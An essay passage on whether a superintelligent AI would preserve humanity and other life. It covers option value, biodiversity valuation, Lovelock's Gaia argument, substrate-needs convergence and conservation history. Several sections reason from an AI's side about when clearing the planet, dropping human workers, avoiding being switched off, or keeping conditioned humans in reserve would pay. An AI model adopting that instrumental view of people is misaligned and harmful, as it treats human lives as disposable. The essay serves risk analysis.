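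Economists worked out the argument in the 1970s for people deciding whether to develop wild land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) showed that someone who expects to learn more should be slower to do something irreversible than a comparison of average benefits would suggest. Arrow and Fisher called the extra value of waiting "quasi-option value". It exists only if the act is irreversible, the decision-maker is uncertain about what it would lose, and it expects to learn something relevant before its next chance to decide.

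### A forest that might be useful

Suppose an AI can clear a forest in either of two periods. Cleared land yields 10 units of whatever the AI values in each period, so clearing it now yields 20 in all. The standing forest yields nothing in the first period. In the second, it yields 80 if it turns out to contain something the AI needs, and nothing if it doesn't. The AI thinks there is a 25% chance that it does.

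If the AI doesn't expect to learn any more, preserving the forest is worth 0.25 × 80 = 20 on average. Clearing it is also worth 20, so the AI could do either.

Now suppose the AI will find out before the second period whether it needs the forest. If it does, it keeps the forest and gets 80. If it doesn't, it clears the forest and still gets 10. Waiting is therefore worth

0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 10 = 27.5,

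and the quasi-option value is 27.5 − 20 = 7.5.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a general formula, which for this example becomes

quasi-option value = E[max(K, C)] − max(E[K], E[C]).

K and C are the second-period yields from keeping the forest and from clearing it, and E means the average over all the possibilities. The first term is 27.5, and the second is the larger of 20 and 10. The result can never be negative, because an agent that has learned something can always ignore it and do what it would have done anyway. Fisher also points out that it doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. An AI that cared only about average results would wait too. (He admits that generations of analysts, himself included, simply put averages in place of the uncertain benefits and so left this value out.)

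A positive quasi-option value may still be too small to save the forest. If the AI gives the forest only a 5% chance of being useful, waiting is worth

0.05 × 80 + 0.95 × 10 = 13.5,

and the AI does better by clearing it at once for 20. The opportunity to learn adds 3.5 to the value of waiting, but waiting costs the 10 that the land would have yielded in the first period. In this example, the AI should wait only if the chance is more than 1 in 7.

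An AI's chance of needing something from humanity therefore has to be large enough to outweigh what the AI would lose by waiting. A tiny chance of needing, say, knowledge that would defeat the forum writer's screwdriver-maker is not enough by itself, even though the loss would be permanent.

### When there is no reason to wait

Irreversibility comes in degrees, according to OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis. A new forest may grow on abandoned farmland and look much like the old one, although its ecology is different, and the chapter allows that people may one day recreate extinct species as in *Jurassic Park*. If the AI in the example could rebuild its forest for 20, it could clear the land now, collect 10, and rebuild only if it turned out to need the forest. This plan is worth

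10 + 0.25 × (80 − 20) + 0.75 × 10 = 32.5,

which is better than waiting. The same is true for any rebuilding cost below 40.

Waiting is also pointless if the AI won't learn anything from it. Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives over time whether or not anyone develops the land. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning". But some information comes only from development. For example, an AI that wanted to know how much metal lay under a forest might have to dig up part of the forest.

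Delay can also have irreversible consequences. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy, where postponing action avoids sunk costs but allows permanent warming. Similarly, an AI that left people alone while it studied them might give them time to build a rival or switch it off.

The argument is less certain when the AI can clear part of the forest and keep the rest. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for caution holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails for a decision-maker that is very reluctant to accept less now for more later.

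Few studies have measured how much quasi-option value matters. In one that the OECD describes, uncertainty about the value of Costa Rica's tropical forests justified some extra conservation, but it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. A survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa found a much larger effect, although it covered only 158 people. The chance to wait a year and learn more was worth over 75% of what people would pay on average for cleaner water.

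### What one more species is worth

Drug companies have faced a choice like the AI's. Many medicines come from plants, and nobody can test an extinct plant. Some conservationists therefore hoped that companies would pay to protect forests in order to keep searching them for drugs, a practice called bioprospecting.

Simpson, Sedjo and Reid (1996), in *Valuing Biodiversity for Use in Pharmaceutical Research*, calculated an upper limit on what one more species would add to such a search. In their model, a company looks for a particular product by testing one species after another, and stops when it succeeds. One more species therefore helps only if all the others fail. Its value to a single search is

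v = (pR − c)(1 − p)^N,

where p is the chance that a species supplies the product, R is the revenue from a success, c is the cost of a test, and N is the number of species.

Costello and Ward (2007), in *Search, bioprospecting, and biodiversity conservation*, list the figures that Simpson and colleagues used. There are 250,000 plant species, each with about a 1 in 83,000 chance of success in a given search. A success brings in $450 million and a test costs $3,600, so the average net gain per test is $5,400 − $3,600 = $1,800. But an extra species adds value only if all the others fail, which has a 5% chance, so it is worth about $90 to each search. With 10 or 11 searches a year forever, and future earnings discounted at 10% a year, each species is worth about $9,400. Land in western Ecuador, the richest region Simpson's group considered, is worth $21 a hectare on this basis.

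Changing the chance of success does not easily make an extra species worth much more. If the chance were a third lower, a test would only just cover its cost, and the extra species would be worth nothing. If the chance were ten times higher, some other species would almost certainly supply the product, and the extra one would be worth less than a cent. Resources for the Future's *Biodiversity Prospecting* explains that if useful species are common, they are redundant, and if they are rare enough not to be redundant, any particular species is very unlikely to be useful.

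On the same assumptions, all the species together are worth about $15 billion, far more than these figures suggest. But a random half of them would still be worth about 82% as much, because half the species would usually be enough to find the product. An AI that valued plants only in this way would be very foolish to destroy them all, but it would lose much less by destroying half.

Rausser and Small (2000) objected in *Valuing Research Leads* that companies use scientific knowledge to choose the most promising plants rather than testing blindly, and that those plants can be worth much more than an average one. A company might start with relatives of a plant that had already produced a drug and avoid thousands of other tests. Rausser and Small valued the same land in western Ecuador at $9,177 a hectare, more than 400 times the earlier estimate.

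Costello and Ward then repeated the calculation using Rausser and Small's figures but searching in random order. The value fell only to $8,836. Even when the company tested the least promising places first, the value was $8,455. Searching in a good order saves on tests, but most of a species' value comes from the possibility that it succeeds where all the others fail, which doesn't depend on the order. Nearly all of the disagreement came from other assumptions.

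| Assumption | Simpson and colleagues | Rausser and Small | Effect on the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant species that could supply the drug | 250,000 | 39,605 | × 12.5 |
| Share of species lost when a region loses 1% of its habitat | 0.25% | 1% | × 4 |
| Searches per year | 10.5 | 26.4 | × 2.5 |
| Cost of testing a species | $3,600 | $914 | × 2.5 |

These differences and a small discounting error multiply the value by 344, from $21 to $7,095. Differences in quality between regions raise it to $8,836, and the order of the search accounts for the rest.

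The largest factor comes from ignoring every plant outside 18 especially rich regions. Costello and Ward call this unrealistic because any plant could supply a drug. They collected a plausible range for each figure from published research and interviews with laboratories. Their average estimate for the most valuable region was $1.23 a hectare, or $14 if companies know which species are promising and test those first. Actual spending was also modest. The drug company Merck invested less than $5 million in a celebrated agreement with Costa Rica's biodiversity institute.

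These figures cover only what a company can earn from drugs, so they are a poor guide to everything an AI could learn from a forest. Simpson and Craft (1996), in *The Social Value of Using Biodiversity in New Pharmaceutical Product Research*, point out that most such estimates leave out the full benefit to society. An AI using a discovery for its own purposes might get all of that benefit. But one more plant would still be worth little to the AI whenever it could learn the same thing from many species.

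Each remaining species becomes more valuable as others disappear. If only 62,500 plant species survived, Costello and Ward's average estimate for the most valuable land would rise to $700 a hectare. An AI clearing the planet might therefore reach a point where stopping was worthwhile, but only after a mass extinction.

### Choosing what to put on the ark

An AI that keeps only some species has to choose which ones. *What to Preserve* (Weitzman, 1993) sets out a method for choosing and applies it to the world's 15 species of crane. The method starts with the genetic distance between each pair of species. Biologists had measured this by joining a strand of DNA from one species to a strand from another and heating them until they separated, which took less heat when the species differed more.

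Weitzman then defines the diversity of a collection S as

V(S) = the maximum, over all species i in S, of [V(S without i) + distance from i to its nearest relative in the rest of S].

In practice, this means adding the species one at a time, in the order that gives the highest total. With three cranes, for example, the black crowned crane counts for 680, its distance from the nearest bird outside the crane family. The whooping crane adds 399, its distance from the black crowned crane. The grey crowned crane adds only 86, because it is a close relative of the black crowned crane. The total is 1,165. Someone who could keep only two species would do best with the black crowned crane and the whooping crane, which preserve 93% of the diversity, compared with 66% for the two crowned cranes.

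Some species are nearly duplicates on this measure. The Eurasian crane and the hooded crane are only 7 apart, so an AI that kept one would have little reason to keep the other.

Weitzman found that a small improvement in the sandhill crane's chances of survival would do more for diversity than the same improvement in the whooping crane's, although crane experts gave the whooping crane a 35% chance of dying out in the wild within 50 years and the sandhill crane only 1%. The sandhill crane has no close relatives, while the whooping crane has several that would probably survive it. Weitzman cautions that it may be much cheaper to help an endangered species than to make a safe one safer. When he allowed for this, the Siberian crane ranked first because it is both endangered and distinctive.

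*The Noah's Ark Problem* (Weitzman, 1998) compares a limited conservation budget to an ark too small for every species. Each place on the ark stands for spending that improves a species' chance of survival. The best plan is usually to give a favoured group as much protection as possible and the rest the minimum, instead of giving every species a little.

*Marty Weitzman's Noah's Ark Problem* (2019), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, illustrates this with two species that have survival chances of 99% and 1%. Noah can raise either chance by one percentage point for the same cost, and he should choose the species that is already nearly safe. Weitzman compares species to libraries that hold some of the same books. Raising the first library's chance to 100% makes the shared books 0.99 percentage points more likely to survive, because the second library would almost certainly have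 burned down. Raising the second library's chance to 2% adds only 0.01 points, because the first library would almost certainly have survived anyway. The unique books in whichever library he helps gain one percentage point.

For practical use, Weitzman derived a simple rule that is approximately right. Noah should board the species with the highest scores on

score = (D + U) × ΔP ÷ C,

where D is how distinctive the species is, U is any other value it has, ΔP is how much boarding improves its chance of survival, and C is the cost. U covers the appeal of pandas and the usefulness of goats. An AI that wanted living things only for information would presumably put U close to zero for most species, and would keep a beetle with no living relatives before a much-loved songbird with dozens.

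Humans would rank low on this list if the AI measured distinctiveness by genes, because chimpanzees are such close relatives, but much higher if it counted languages, laws and machines. Weitzman allows for measures of distance other than genetic ones and says the method could in principle apply to individuals as well as species. Applied to people, it would give the AI a reason to keep people who speak different languages, but very little reason to keep both twins in an identical pair.

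A varied sample of living things would still need somewhere to live, and most species depend on others, but the sample might not need much of the Earth. The 34 regions that Costello and Ward list contain about 150,000 plant species found nowhere else, which is 60% of all known plant species. The remaining vegetation in these regions covers only about 2.3% of the world's land. Isolated reserves would lose some species over time, so the AI might need to keep more land than this or move animals and seeds between the reserves, but it could still use most of the planet for something else.

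### What changes for a superintelligence

A superintelligence could gain much more from a discovery than a drug company does. If a success were worth 100 times as much in Simpson and colleagues' formula, with everything else the same, one more plant species would be worth about $2.8 million instead of $9,400. But a superintelligence would probably also be better at getting what it needed from the species it already had. If this made each species ten times as likely to yield a success, one more would be worth less than a cent. Greater ability could therefore cancel the effect of more valuable discoveries, at least for questions that could be answered by studying any of many species.

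An AI might also settle its doubts sooner. If the AI with the forest could find out today whether it needed the forest, it would have no reason to wait for the second period, and three times out of four it would clear the land today.

A longer future has the opposite effect. Suppose the second period is ten times as long, so that cleared land yields 100 in it and a useful forest yields 800. Clearing now is then worth 110. Even with a 5% chance that the forest is useful, waiting is worth 0.05 × 800 + 0.95 × 100 = 135, so the AI should wait. Waiting is now better if the chance is above about 1 in 70, because losing the use of the land for one short period matters less when the future is long. A superintelligence that expected to last for millions of years might leave the forest standing for a very small chance of learning something important.

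However, such an AI would have better alternatives to the living forest than we do. The table compares the two plans when there is a 25% chance that the AI needs the forest. "Records" means that the AI scans the forest before clearing it and can later get half of the forest's value from the scans. "Rebuilding" means that the AI can recreate the forest for 20 if it later finds that it needs it. Both cases assume that making the records uses no resources.

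| Situation | Clear now | Wait and learn |
|---|---|---|
| Short future | 20 | 27.5 |
| Short future, with records | 30 | 27.5 |
| Short future, with rebuilding | 32.5 | 27.5 |
| Long future | 110 | 275 |
| Long future, with records | 210 | 275 |
| Long future, with rebuilding | 280 | 275 |

Records that keep only half of the forest's value are good enough when the future is short, but not when it is long. As the future gets longer, the loss from delay becomes negligible, and the choice depends on the comparison in the preservation argument: whether the living forest is worth more than the records and the use of the land combined. In this example, the AI has a reason to wait unless the records supply at least 87.5% of the forest's value.

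Rebuilding is a more serious threat to the forest, because a longer future doesn't make it less attractive. An AI that can rebuild the forest loses only the resources it uses to do so in the second period. It will clear the land now if the value of those resources, multiplied by the chance that it will need the forest, is less than the 10 it gains by starting early. A less useful forest is in even more danger, since the AI is less likely to have to rebuild it. If the inhabitants were people, creating a new population would not help those the AI had killed.

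An AI would therefore have the strongest reasons to wait if it could clear the Earth but was still poor at scanning and recreating what lives here. It would have much left to learn and could easily regret an extinction. Those reasons would weaken as its records improved, and would mostly disappear once it could grow a working rainforest from stored data using fewer resources than it gained from using the land in the meantime.

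## Whether an AI would need a living planet

An AI that could learn nothing more from a forest might still need forests to keep itself running. Farmers sow wheat because they depend on it, and very few do so out of curiosity. An AI that depended on living things in the same way would protect them even if it were neither curious nor kind. Lovelock thought an AI would need living things to keep the Earth cool. Other writers think it would need people to run and repair its machinery.

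### Lovelock's argument

Lovelock made his case in *Novacene* (2019). He expected today's AI to lead to "cyborgs", his term for fleshless machines that design and build themselves. *Our Cyborg Progeny*, a review in the London Review of Books, criticizes the book for having no citations and calls it "a bit nuts". Still, the book contains an argument that readers can check step by step.

1. The machines will live on Earth, because nowhere else in the solar system would suit them better.
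2. They could not survive on an Earth that became too hot.
3. The Sun is slowly getting brighter, and would overheat the Earth if nothing counteracted it.
4. Living things counteract it.
5. Machines could not do this without them.
6. The machines will therefore keep living things, including us.

In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), a book extract published in Nautilus, James Lovelock concludes that humans and machines will not go to war because "Gaia will keep the peace". Gaia is his name for all living things and their surroundings, which he thought worked together to keep the planet habitable.

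Living things cool the Earth. NZ Herald gives Lovelock's example of a conifer that stays cooler than the slate roof next to it on a hot day because the tree evaporates water. Over longer periods, the carbon dioxide that plants and algae take out of the air matters more. The chalk cliffs at Beachy Head, for example, are made of the shells of ocean algae and hold carbon that would otherwise be warming the planet. Other organisms help plants and algae do this. The London Review of Books notes that fungi on tree roots affect how much carbon dioxide the trees absorb, and that whale dung fertilises algae.

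Scientists have argued for decades about whether life regulates the climate or merely affects it. Lovelock and the atmospheric scientist Andrew Watson built a computer model, Daisyworld, to show how regulation could arise. Black daisies absorb sunlight and spread while the planet is cold. As its sun brightens, white daisies, which reflect sunlight, take over. This keeps the temperature mild without any deliberate control. For the real Earth, Watson later suggested instead that complex life could only have evolved on a planet whose climate happened to stay stable. If he is right, the Earth's long mild spell may be partly luck, and it would be risky for an AI to rely on living things to keep the climate stable.

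### How hot is too hot?

In *Gaia's Fever*, another extract from the book, Lovelock puts the temperature limit for any kind of life on an ocean planet at 47°C. The Earth's average is now about 15°C. Some of his evidence comes from the 1940s, when he and a colleague burned their own skin to test how much heat it could stand. A copper rod at 50°C caused a first-degree burn in one minute, while lower temperatures caused no burn in five minutes.

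We can learn a lot about skin from that experiment, but not much about life in general. Lovelock admits that some microbes live at about 120°C, though they grow slowly. Centauri Dreams' *The Long Afternoon of Earth* (2024) describes research that puts the limit for land plants at 65°C, because one grass survives that temperature in volcanically heated ground with the help of a fungus.

*Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says* (Powell, 2019) reports one version of Lovelock's claim, in which neither we nor the cyborgs could tolerate more than about 50°C. This is wrong about the chips we already have. Manufacturers commonly rate ordinary chips for surroundings of up to 70°C, and chips for cars for up to 125°C. NASA engineers have run simple silicon carbide circuits for weeks at about 460°C, in a chamber that simulates the surface of Venus.

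The version in *Gaia's Fever* is more careful. There, 47°C matters because a planet that hot would keep getting hotter. Water vapour traps heat, so a warmer ocean would evaporate faster and warm the air further, until the Earth ended up like Venus. On the way, the steam might become hot and dense enough to dissolve rock. Machines would have good reason to prevent this. But Lovelock thinks the Earth is very unlikely to reach 47°C in any future we can imagine. He suggests the tipping point might come at 30°C, but says nobody knows.

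### Mirrors instead of trees

The fifth step is the weakest because, according to Powell, Lovelock himself thought the cyborgs could easily cool the planet with large engineering projects, such as covering parts of the Earth's surface with mirrors. The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock* also mentions such projects alongside the preservation of life.

The Sun brightens so slowly that an AI could fairly easily keep the planet cool without living things. By Lovelock's figures, the Sun's output has risen by 20% in 3.5 billion years, or less than 1% every 100 million years. Mirrors that reflected an extra 1% of sunlight back into space would therefore offset more than 100 million years of brightening. An AI might also remove carbon dioxide chemically, or leave the planet hot and cool only its own buildings, as data centres do now.

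A large machine economy could also have a heating problem that forests would do little to solve. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) points out that even clean power from nuclear fusion ends up as heat. People now use about 20 terawatts, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If machines used 60 times as much energy as we do, and got it from fusion, their waste heat would warm the Earth about as much as a 1% brighter Sun. More trees could offset some of that warming by absorbing carbon dioxide, but they would take up a lot of land that could hold mirrors to reflect sunlight.

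The final step, from needing living things to needing people, is hard to defend. In BBC Science Focus' *James Lovelock*, an interviewer asked Lovelock whether the machines would need us because we are an integral part of the system, and he answered "Exactly, yes". But algae were cooling the Earth long before there were people, and people are now heating it by burning fossil fuels. An AI that wanted a cool planet might therefore see us as the first problem to address.

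Lovelock did not expect the arrangement to last. He wrote that the machines would need the living world "initially at least", and hoped only that humans and the rest of Gaia would have a peaceful retirement. He thought the machines might later replace plants with silicon versions that generate electricity, and trees with ones that bear batteries instead of fruit. Oxygen levels would then fall, the sky would turn brown, and "organic Gaia will probably die", as Powell quotes him. The Economist's headline about cyborgs saving humanity describes only the early part of his prediction.

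### People as a workforce

Some optimists compare us to bees. People could probably exterminate bees, but they don't want to, because bees pollinate crops. A bee that worried about humans thousands of years ago would not have foreseen that we would breed bees and build hives for them. An AI might likewise find that we do something for it that is not worth replacing.

AIs still need people to keep them running. In 2026, they can write a great deal of software, but people mine the copper, build the chip factories, repair the power lines and replace broken parts in data centres. No company runs this whole chain without human workers. If everyone died tomorrow, many power stations would probably stop within days, and the AIs would stop too. An AI that understood this and wanted to keep running would have a strong reason not to kill people as long as it depended on their work.

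An advanced AI would also need a large number of humans. The people who make chips depend on suppliers of chemicals and machine tools, and all of them need farmers, doctors and teachers. An AI that kept only a few thousand technicians would soon run out of chips.

An AI would no longer need to preserve people for their labor once robots could do the same work, and perhaps somewhat earlier. Suppose an AI has enough spare chips and other parts to last ten years, and enough robots to keep the power on. If it expects to automate the remaining jobs within six years, it can already manage without people. Depending on people also gives the AI a reason to build those robots, because workers could shut it down by going on strike.

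Forecasts of when machines could supply themselves are little more than informed guesses. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes industries gradually automating until they can sustain an economy without humans, after which humanity dies out. He estimates a 44% chance of such a disaster between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. On that view, our usefulness might protect us for a couple of decades.

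Pueyo gives the best reason to think that human labour could last longer. Human bodies are made of common elements that nature recycles, whereas most machines need materials that are becoming scarcer. If this scarcity made robots expensive to build, an AI might give physical work to people, who are already numerous. It would still take over management and any other job that needs a lot of thought.

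The energy needed to feed people counts against an AI keeping them as workers. A person runs on only about 100 watts, but all of it has to come from food. A good wheat field yields about 0.4 watts of food energy per square metre, averaged over the year, while a solar farm yields 5 to 10 watts of electricity. If solar panels replaced the wheat, the field that feeds one worker could supply a robot with more than ten times as much power. People would remain competitive only if building the robot took so much energy or scarce material that it cancelled this advantage.

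Pueyo doesn't think workers would do well even then. Competing firms would push wages down to what people needed to survive and work, and might use advertising and psychological pressure to make them want to work more. If human labour stopped being competitive, wages would fall to zero. American farms had more than 25 million horses and mules in 1920 but only about 3 million in 1960, after tractors had taken over most of their work. Some of the remaining owners kept horses simply because they liked them.

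### Humans in reserve

An AI with a complete robot workforce might still keep some people for emergencies. Musk has suggested that humans could be a safeguard for unreliable digital minds. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on AI extinction, argues that a severe solar flare or an electromagnetic pulse might disable computers and robots together, but people would survive it and could improvise repairs.

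A good backup does not fail at the same time as the thing it backs up, and people meet this condition better than a second set of running robots would. But an AI could also keep switched-off robots in shielded vaults, where they would need no food and could not rebel. The writer A. Nobody concedes that a superintelligence would not truly need us and could probably design something better. Humans make most sense as a backup for an early AI that does not yet know how its own machines might fail.

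If an AI kept people for their ability to improvise, the writer A. Nobody expects it would keep as few as possible, control whether they have children, and condition them from birth so that they never imagine another way of life. They might be comfortable and even happy. However, the more thoroughly the AI conditioned them, the worse they might be at improvising. It might also decide that any risk of rebellion was too high and keep no one.

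### Substrate-needs convergence

Lovelock expected shared needs to keep machines and living things at peace. The philosopher Forrest Landry thinks their needs are so different that machines would eventually make the Earth unfit for living things. His argument is called substrate-needs convergence. A substrate is the material something is made of, such as silicon and metal or flesh and blood. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* summarises his work for general readers, and *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* sets out the argument in nine steps, which can be condensed to five.

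1. No system, however intelligent, can foresee everything its actions will cause.
2. An AI that maintains itself keeps changing and replacing its parts, so some parts will behave in ways it did not intend.
3. Changes that help parts to last and multiply will accumulate, as useful mutations do in animals.
4. The AI cannot find and reverse these changes fast enough.
5. The conditions that suit the parts are deadly to organisms, so life dies out as the parts spread.

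Suppose an AI tells a million mining robots to stay out of forests. A software update accidentally makes one batch slightly worse at recognising young trees. That batch finds more ore, so the factories copy its software into the next batch. After many such changes, the robots are digging up forests, although the AI never decided that they should. Landry argues that this would happen even if the AI began with a sincere wish to protect living things. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a short introduction, specifies that the argument applies only to machines that can sustain themselves without outside help, so it concerns a time when they no longer need human workers.

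The first two steps are hard to dispute, but the fifth is hasty. Making silicon wafers takes temperatures and chemicals that would kill a person, but factories contain them, and the finished computers work in a room full of people. But machines don't need oxygen or soil, and damp air corrodes metal, so machines that could choose their own atmosphere might well choose one that we couldn't breathe.

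Most of the dispute is about the fourth step. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* claims only that the argument is plausible and does not try to prove that the necessary control is impossible. A critic in the comments objects that engineers already run complicated systems with very low failure rates. The critic adds that with backups and spare capacity, small errors cancel out instead of adding up, and that a superintelligence should be better at this than we are. A defender of the argument replies that failures occur wherever nobody thought to look, citing the Boeing aircraft that lost a door panel in flight despite inspections meant to prevent it.

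The Boeing example shows that inspections miss things, but it doesn't show that errors accumulate until everything is dead. Engineers could easily notice a missing panel and then check other aircraft for the same fault. Similarly, the AI with the mining robots could count trees from orbit and recall the robots when the number fell. The fourth step would hold only if the AI kept missing the damage, or kept failing to repair it, until no forest was left.

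Storing the AI's original goals safely should also be easy. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that digital error correction could preserve such information for millions or billions of years. Suppose an AI keeps three copies of its goals, each with a one-in-a-million chance of an error in any year, and every year restores any copy that disagrees with the other two. It risks losing the original only if two copies fail in the same year, a chance of about 3 in a trillion. This protects the instruction to spare forests, though the AI must still check that its robots follow it.

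A more ordinary kind of selection might do the same damage without any hidden errors. In Pueyo's thought experiment, firms run by superintelligent machines compete in a market with few legal restraints. What a firm can reinvest is roughly

output − wages − the cost of capital − taxes,

and firms that reinvest more grow faster. A firm that spares a forest gives up output, so firms that clear theirs will outgrow it. Better technology would not necessarily help, since firms might use whatever they saved to expand. This is a serious danger if many AIs compete and nobody can restrain them, but a single AI in control of the planet could avoid it.

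Substrate-needs convergence is therefore far from proven, and its claim that no AI could ever be compatible with life is much too strong. But *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* raises a strong objection to Lovelock. People have some reason to avoid ruining the natural world because they would die with it, but a machine that could run without oxygen, crops or clean water would not have that reason.

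### Which living things would be useful?

An AI that did rely on organisms to cool the planet would care most about the ones that remove carbon dioxide on a large scale. It would protect ocean algae and forests, along with the fungi that help trees grow. It might also keep whales, because their dung fertilises the algae, unless it was easier to fertilise the sea directly.

Even these organisms would have little protection as species. A plantation of one fast-growing tree might absorb as much carbon dioxide as the mixed forest it replaced, and the AI could breed or design an alga that absorbed more than wild algae do. Most species of frog, orchid and beetle have no noticeable effect on the climate, so an AI that wanted only a stable temperature could let them die out.

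An AI that needed workers would have reason to protect some people but not others. If it depended on chip factories, it would have reason to look after the regions that build and supply them, but not a fishing village on the other side of the world. It would also have no reason to keep engineers alive after they retired, except perhaps to stop the younger ones from rebelling.

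## How humans treat the species they study and protect

Chimpanzees do hardly any useful work for people, yet governments set aside forests for them. A superintelligence that needed nothing from us might likewise leave us somewhere to live. Musk has made a similar comparison since at least October 2025, when he said on episode #2404 of *The Joe Rogan Experience* that people could exterminate chimpanzees but protect them instead. According to Speak's transcript, he also mentioned gorillas and admitted that people have encroached on the apes' habitats. He thinks that in a good scenario, an AI would foster human civilisation and care about human happiness.

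In 2018 he had used the same comparison as a warning. When one species of primate became much smarter than the rest, he told Axios, it "pushed all the other ones into a very small habitat". He said the others now live in zoos, or in jungles so narrowly defined that they are like big cages, and that this was one possible outcome for us. By July 2026 he was using chimpanzees to explain why humans would probably not be in charge of AI in ten years, The Indian Express reports. Both the hope and the warning rest on the facts that chimpanzees still exist and that they have lost much of their forest.

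Schmidhuber prefers to compare humans to ants. Being smarter than ants doesn't make people want to kill them, he told BCG, and all the ants on Earth weigh about as much as all the people. Entomologists put the weight at only about a fifth of ours, but they also estimate that there are some 2.5 million ants for every person. Ants are this abundant because they are small, breed fast and live almost everywhere, not because of our goodwill. People could not exterminate them even with a great effort, and a builder who pours concrete over a nest seldom notices it. Humans are more like gorillas, because we are large, slow to breed and easy to find.

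Schmidhuber made his comparison with frogs when The Hindu asked him whether humans could disappear as the Neanderthals did. He thinks the time to fear somebody is when you share goals and have to fight over them. But a logger and an orangutan need the same trees without sharing any goals. About two fifths of amphibian species, including many frogs, are at risk of extinction. Australia's gastric-brooding frog, which raised its young in its stomach, died out in the 1980s while scientists were studying it with great interest. They were investigating how it switched off its stomach acid and hoped to learn something about treating ulcers.

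A fair test of how humans treat other species has to include the extinct ones, because examples of animals that humans have spared come only from species that still exist. Dodos and moas are equally good examples of what happened when a cleverer species arrived. Neanderthals may be another, although researchers still dispute why they vanished.

### What has happened to wild animals

Humans make up 36% of the total weight of mammals, livestock and pets 59%, and wild mammals 5%, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). These figures are similar to a widely cited 2018 estimate by Bar-On and colleagues. The world's dogs weigh about as much as all the wild mammals on land. The figure for wild mammals is uncertain because researchers have population counts for only about 6% of wild land species and used a statistical model for the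 rest, but Our World in Data is confident that the true share is far below 10%.

Wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as people and their animals together, according to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025). They now weigh about 60 million tonnes, while people and their animals weigh 1,100 million, the Weizmann Institute reports. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* warns that the usual estimate of how many large animals lived before humans spread is very uncertain, though newspapers and campaigners often repeat it as if it were certain.

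The total weight of the world's whales, seals and other marine mammals has fallen by about 70% since the 1850s, but only about 2% of their species have died out. If an AI treated us as we have treated them, humanity would survive, but about 5.7 billion of today's 8.2 billion people would be gone.

Extinctions among animals with backbones are also rarer than many people suppose. *Circling the drain* (2022) counts just under 700 species that have disappeared altogether or from the wild in the past 520 years, out of roughly 70,000. Suppose that, without humans, two species in every 10,000 would die out each century, which is towards the high end of biologists' estimates. The expected number would be

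70,000 × 2/10,000 × 5.2 ≈ 73,

so the actual number is nearly ten times as high. It is also a minimum, since many species, especially small invertebrates, have probably died out without anyone recording them. Plants have suffered too. The vegetation on land has lost about half its weight since people began farming.

All seven species of great apes other than humans are endangered or critically endangered. They should be Musk's best case, since they are our closest relatives and scientists have studied them for decades. The western chimpanzee population fell by about 80% between 1990 and 2014. Hunting is one cause, although the law protects great apes throughout their range. People in Central Africa ate about 1.1 million tonnes of wild meat in 2022, according to *Increase in wild animal consumption across Central Africa* (2026). That is more than half the estimated weight of all the mammals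 living in the region's forests in 2000. Increased hunting with guns threatens monkeys and apes, according to the same paper.

Mountain gorillas have done much better. Their number has risen from a few hundred in the 1980s to just over 1,000, thanks to armed guards, vets who treat wounded gorillas in the forest, and tourists who pay large fees to see them. They live in two patches of forest with a combined area about the size of New York City. This is one of the great successes of conservation, but most people would consider it a catastrophe if humanity were reduced to about a thousand people living in two small areas.

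### Does protection grow with wealth and power?

Some optimists accept all this but argue that the trend matters most. They say that people stop cutting down forests to feed themselves as they grow richer and start turning them into national parks, so an AI with enormous wealth could afford to protect everything.

Governments protected almost no land for nature in 1850. By August 2026, protected areas covered 17.36% of the land and 9.81% of the sea, according to Protected Planet's *Discover the world’s protected and conserved areas*. Other areas managed in ways that conserve wildlife bring these figures to 18.45% and 10.03%. The sea's share has grown quickly, from 8.6% in 2024. Governments have promised to protect 30% of both land and sea by 2030. Marine mammals have recovered slightly in recent decades, and wolves and beavers have returned to much of Europe.

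But designating a protected area may do little for the animals in it. IUCN's *World reaches milestone for nature* (2026) notes that many marine reserves have no active management, and that countries have assessed and reported how well management works in reserves covering only 1.3% of the ocean. On land, wildlife often cannot move from one reserve to the next. UNEP-WCMC and IUCN's *Protected Planet Report 2024 Executive Summary* (2024) finds that only 8.52% of land is both protected and connected to other protected land. Kenya is famous for its parks and banned hunting in 1977, but over the next 39 years its rangelands lost on average 68% of the animals in 18 common wild species, while sheep and goats increased by 76%, according to *Extreme Wildlife Declines and Concurrent Increase in Livestock Numbers in Kenya* (2016).

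The cost of protection also matters. Most countries stopped commercial whaling in the 1980s, long after petroleum and vegetable oils had replaced whale oil, so few people lost much. Rich countries can let their own forests grow back partly because they import beef, soya and palm oil from places that are still clearing theirs. Wealth makes people more willing to pay to protect nature, but it also lets them use more natural resources.

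Even if protection does come with wealth, it may come too late. The naturalist Georg Steller described a huge, slow, edible relative of the manatee in 1741, and hunters had exterminated it by 1768. Hunters had also reduced the northern elephant seal to fewer than 100 by the 1890s, but there are now more than 200,000. An AI that killed all but 100 people and then looked after the survivors until they numbered 200,000 would have achieved an equal success in conservation, but this wouldn't help the people it had killed.

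A superintelligence might avoid causing some of this damage. Humans caused many extinctions by accident, for example when rats escaped from their ships, and a better-informed species would have caused fewer. An AI could also become rich so quickly that it never went through a long period of needing to take whatever it could. This would remove ignorance and poverty as causes of extinction, but not indifference, which the argument has to rule out.

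### Smallpox, seeds and an island

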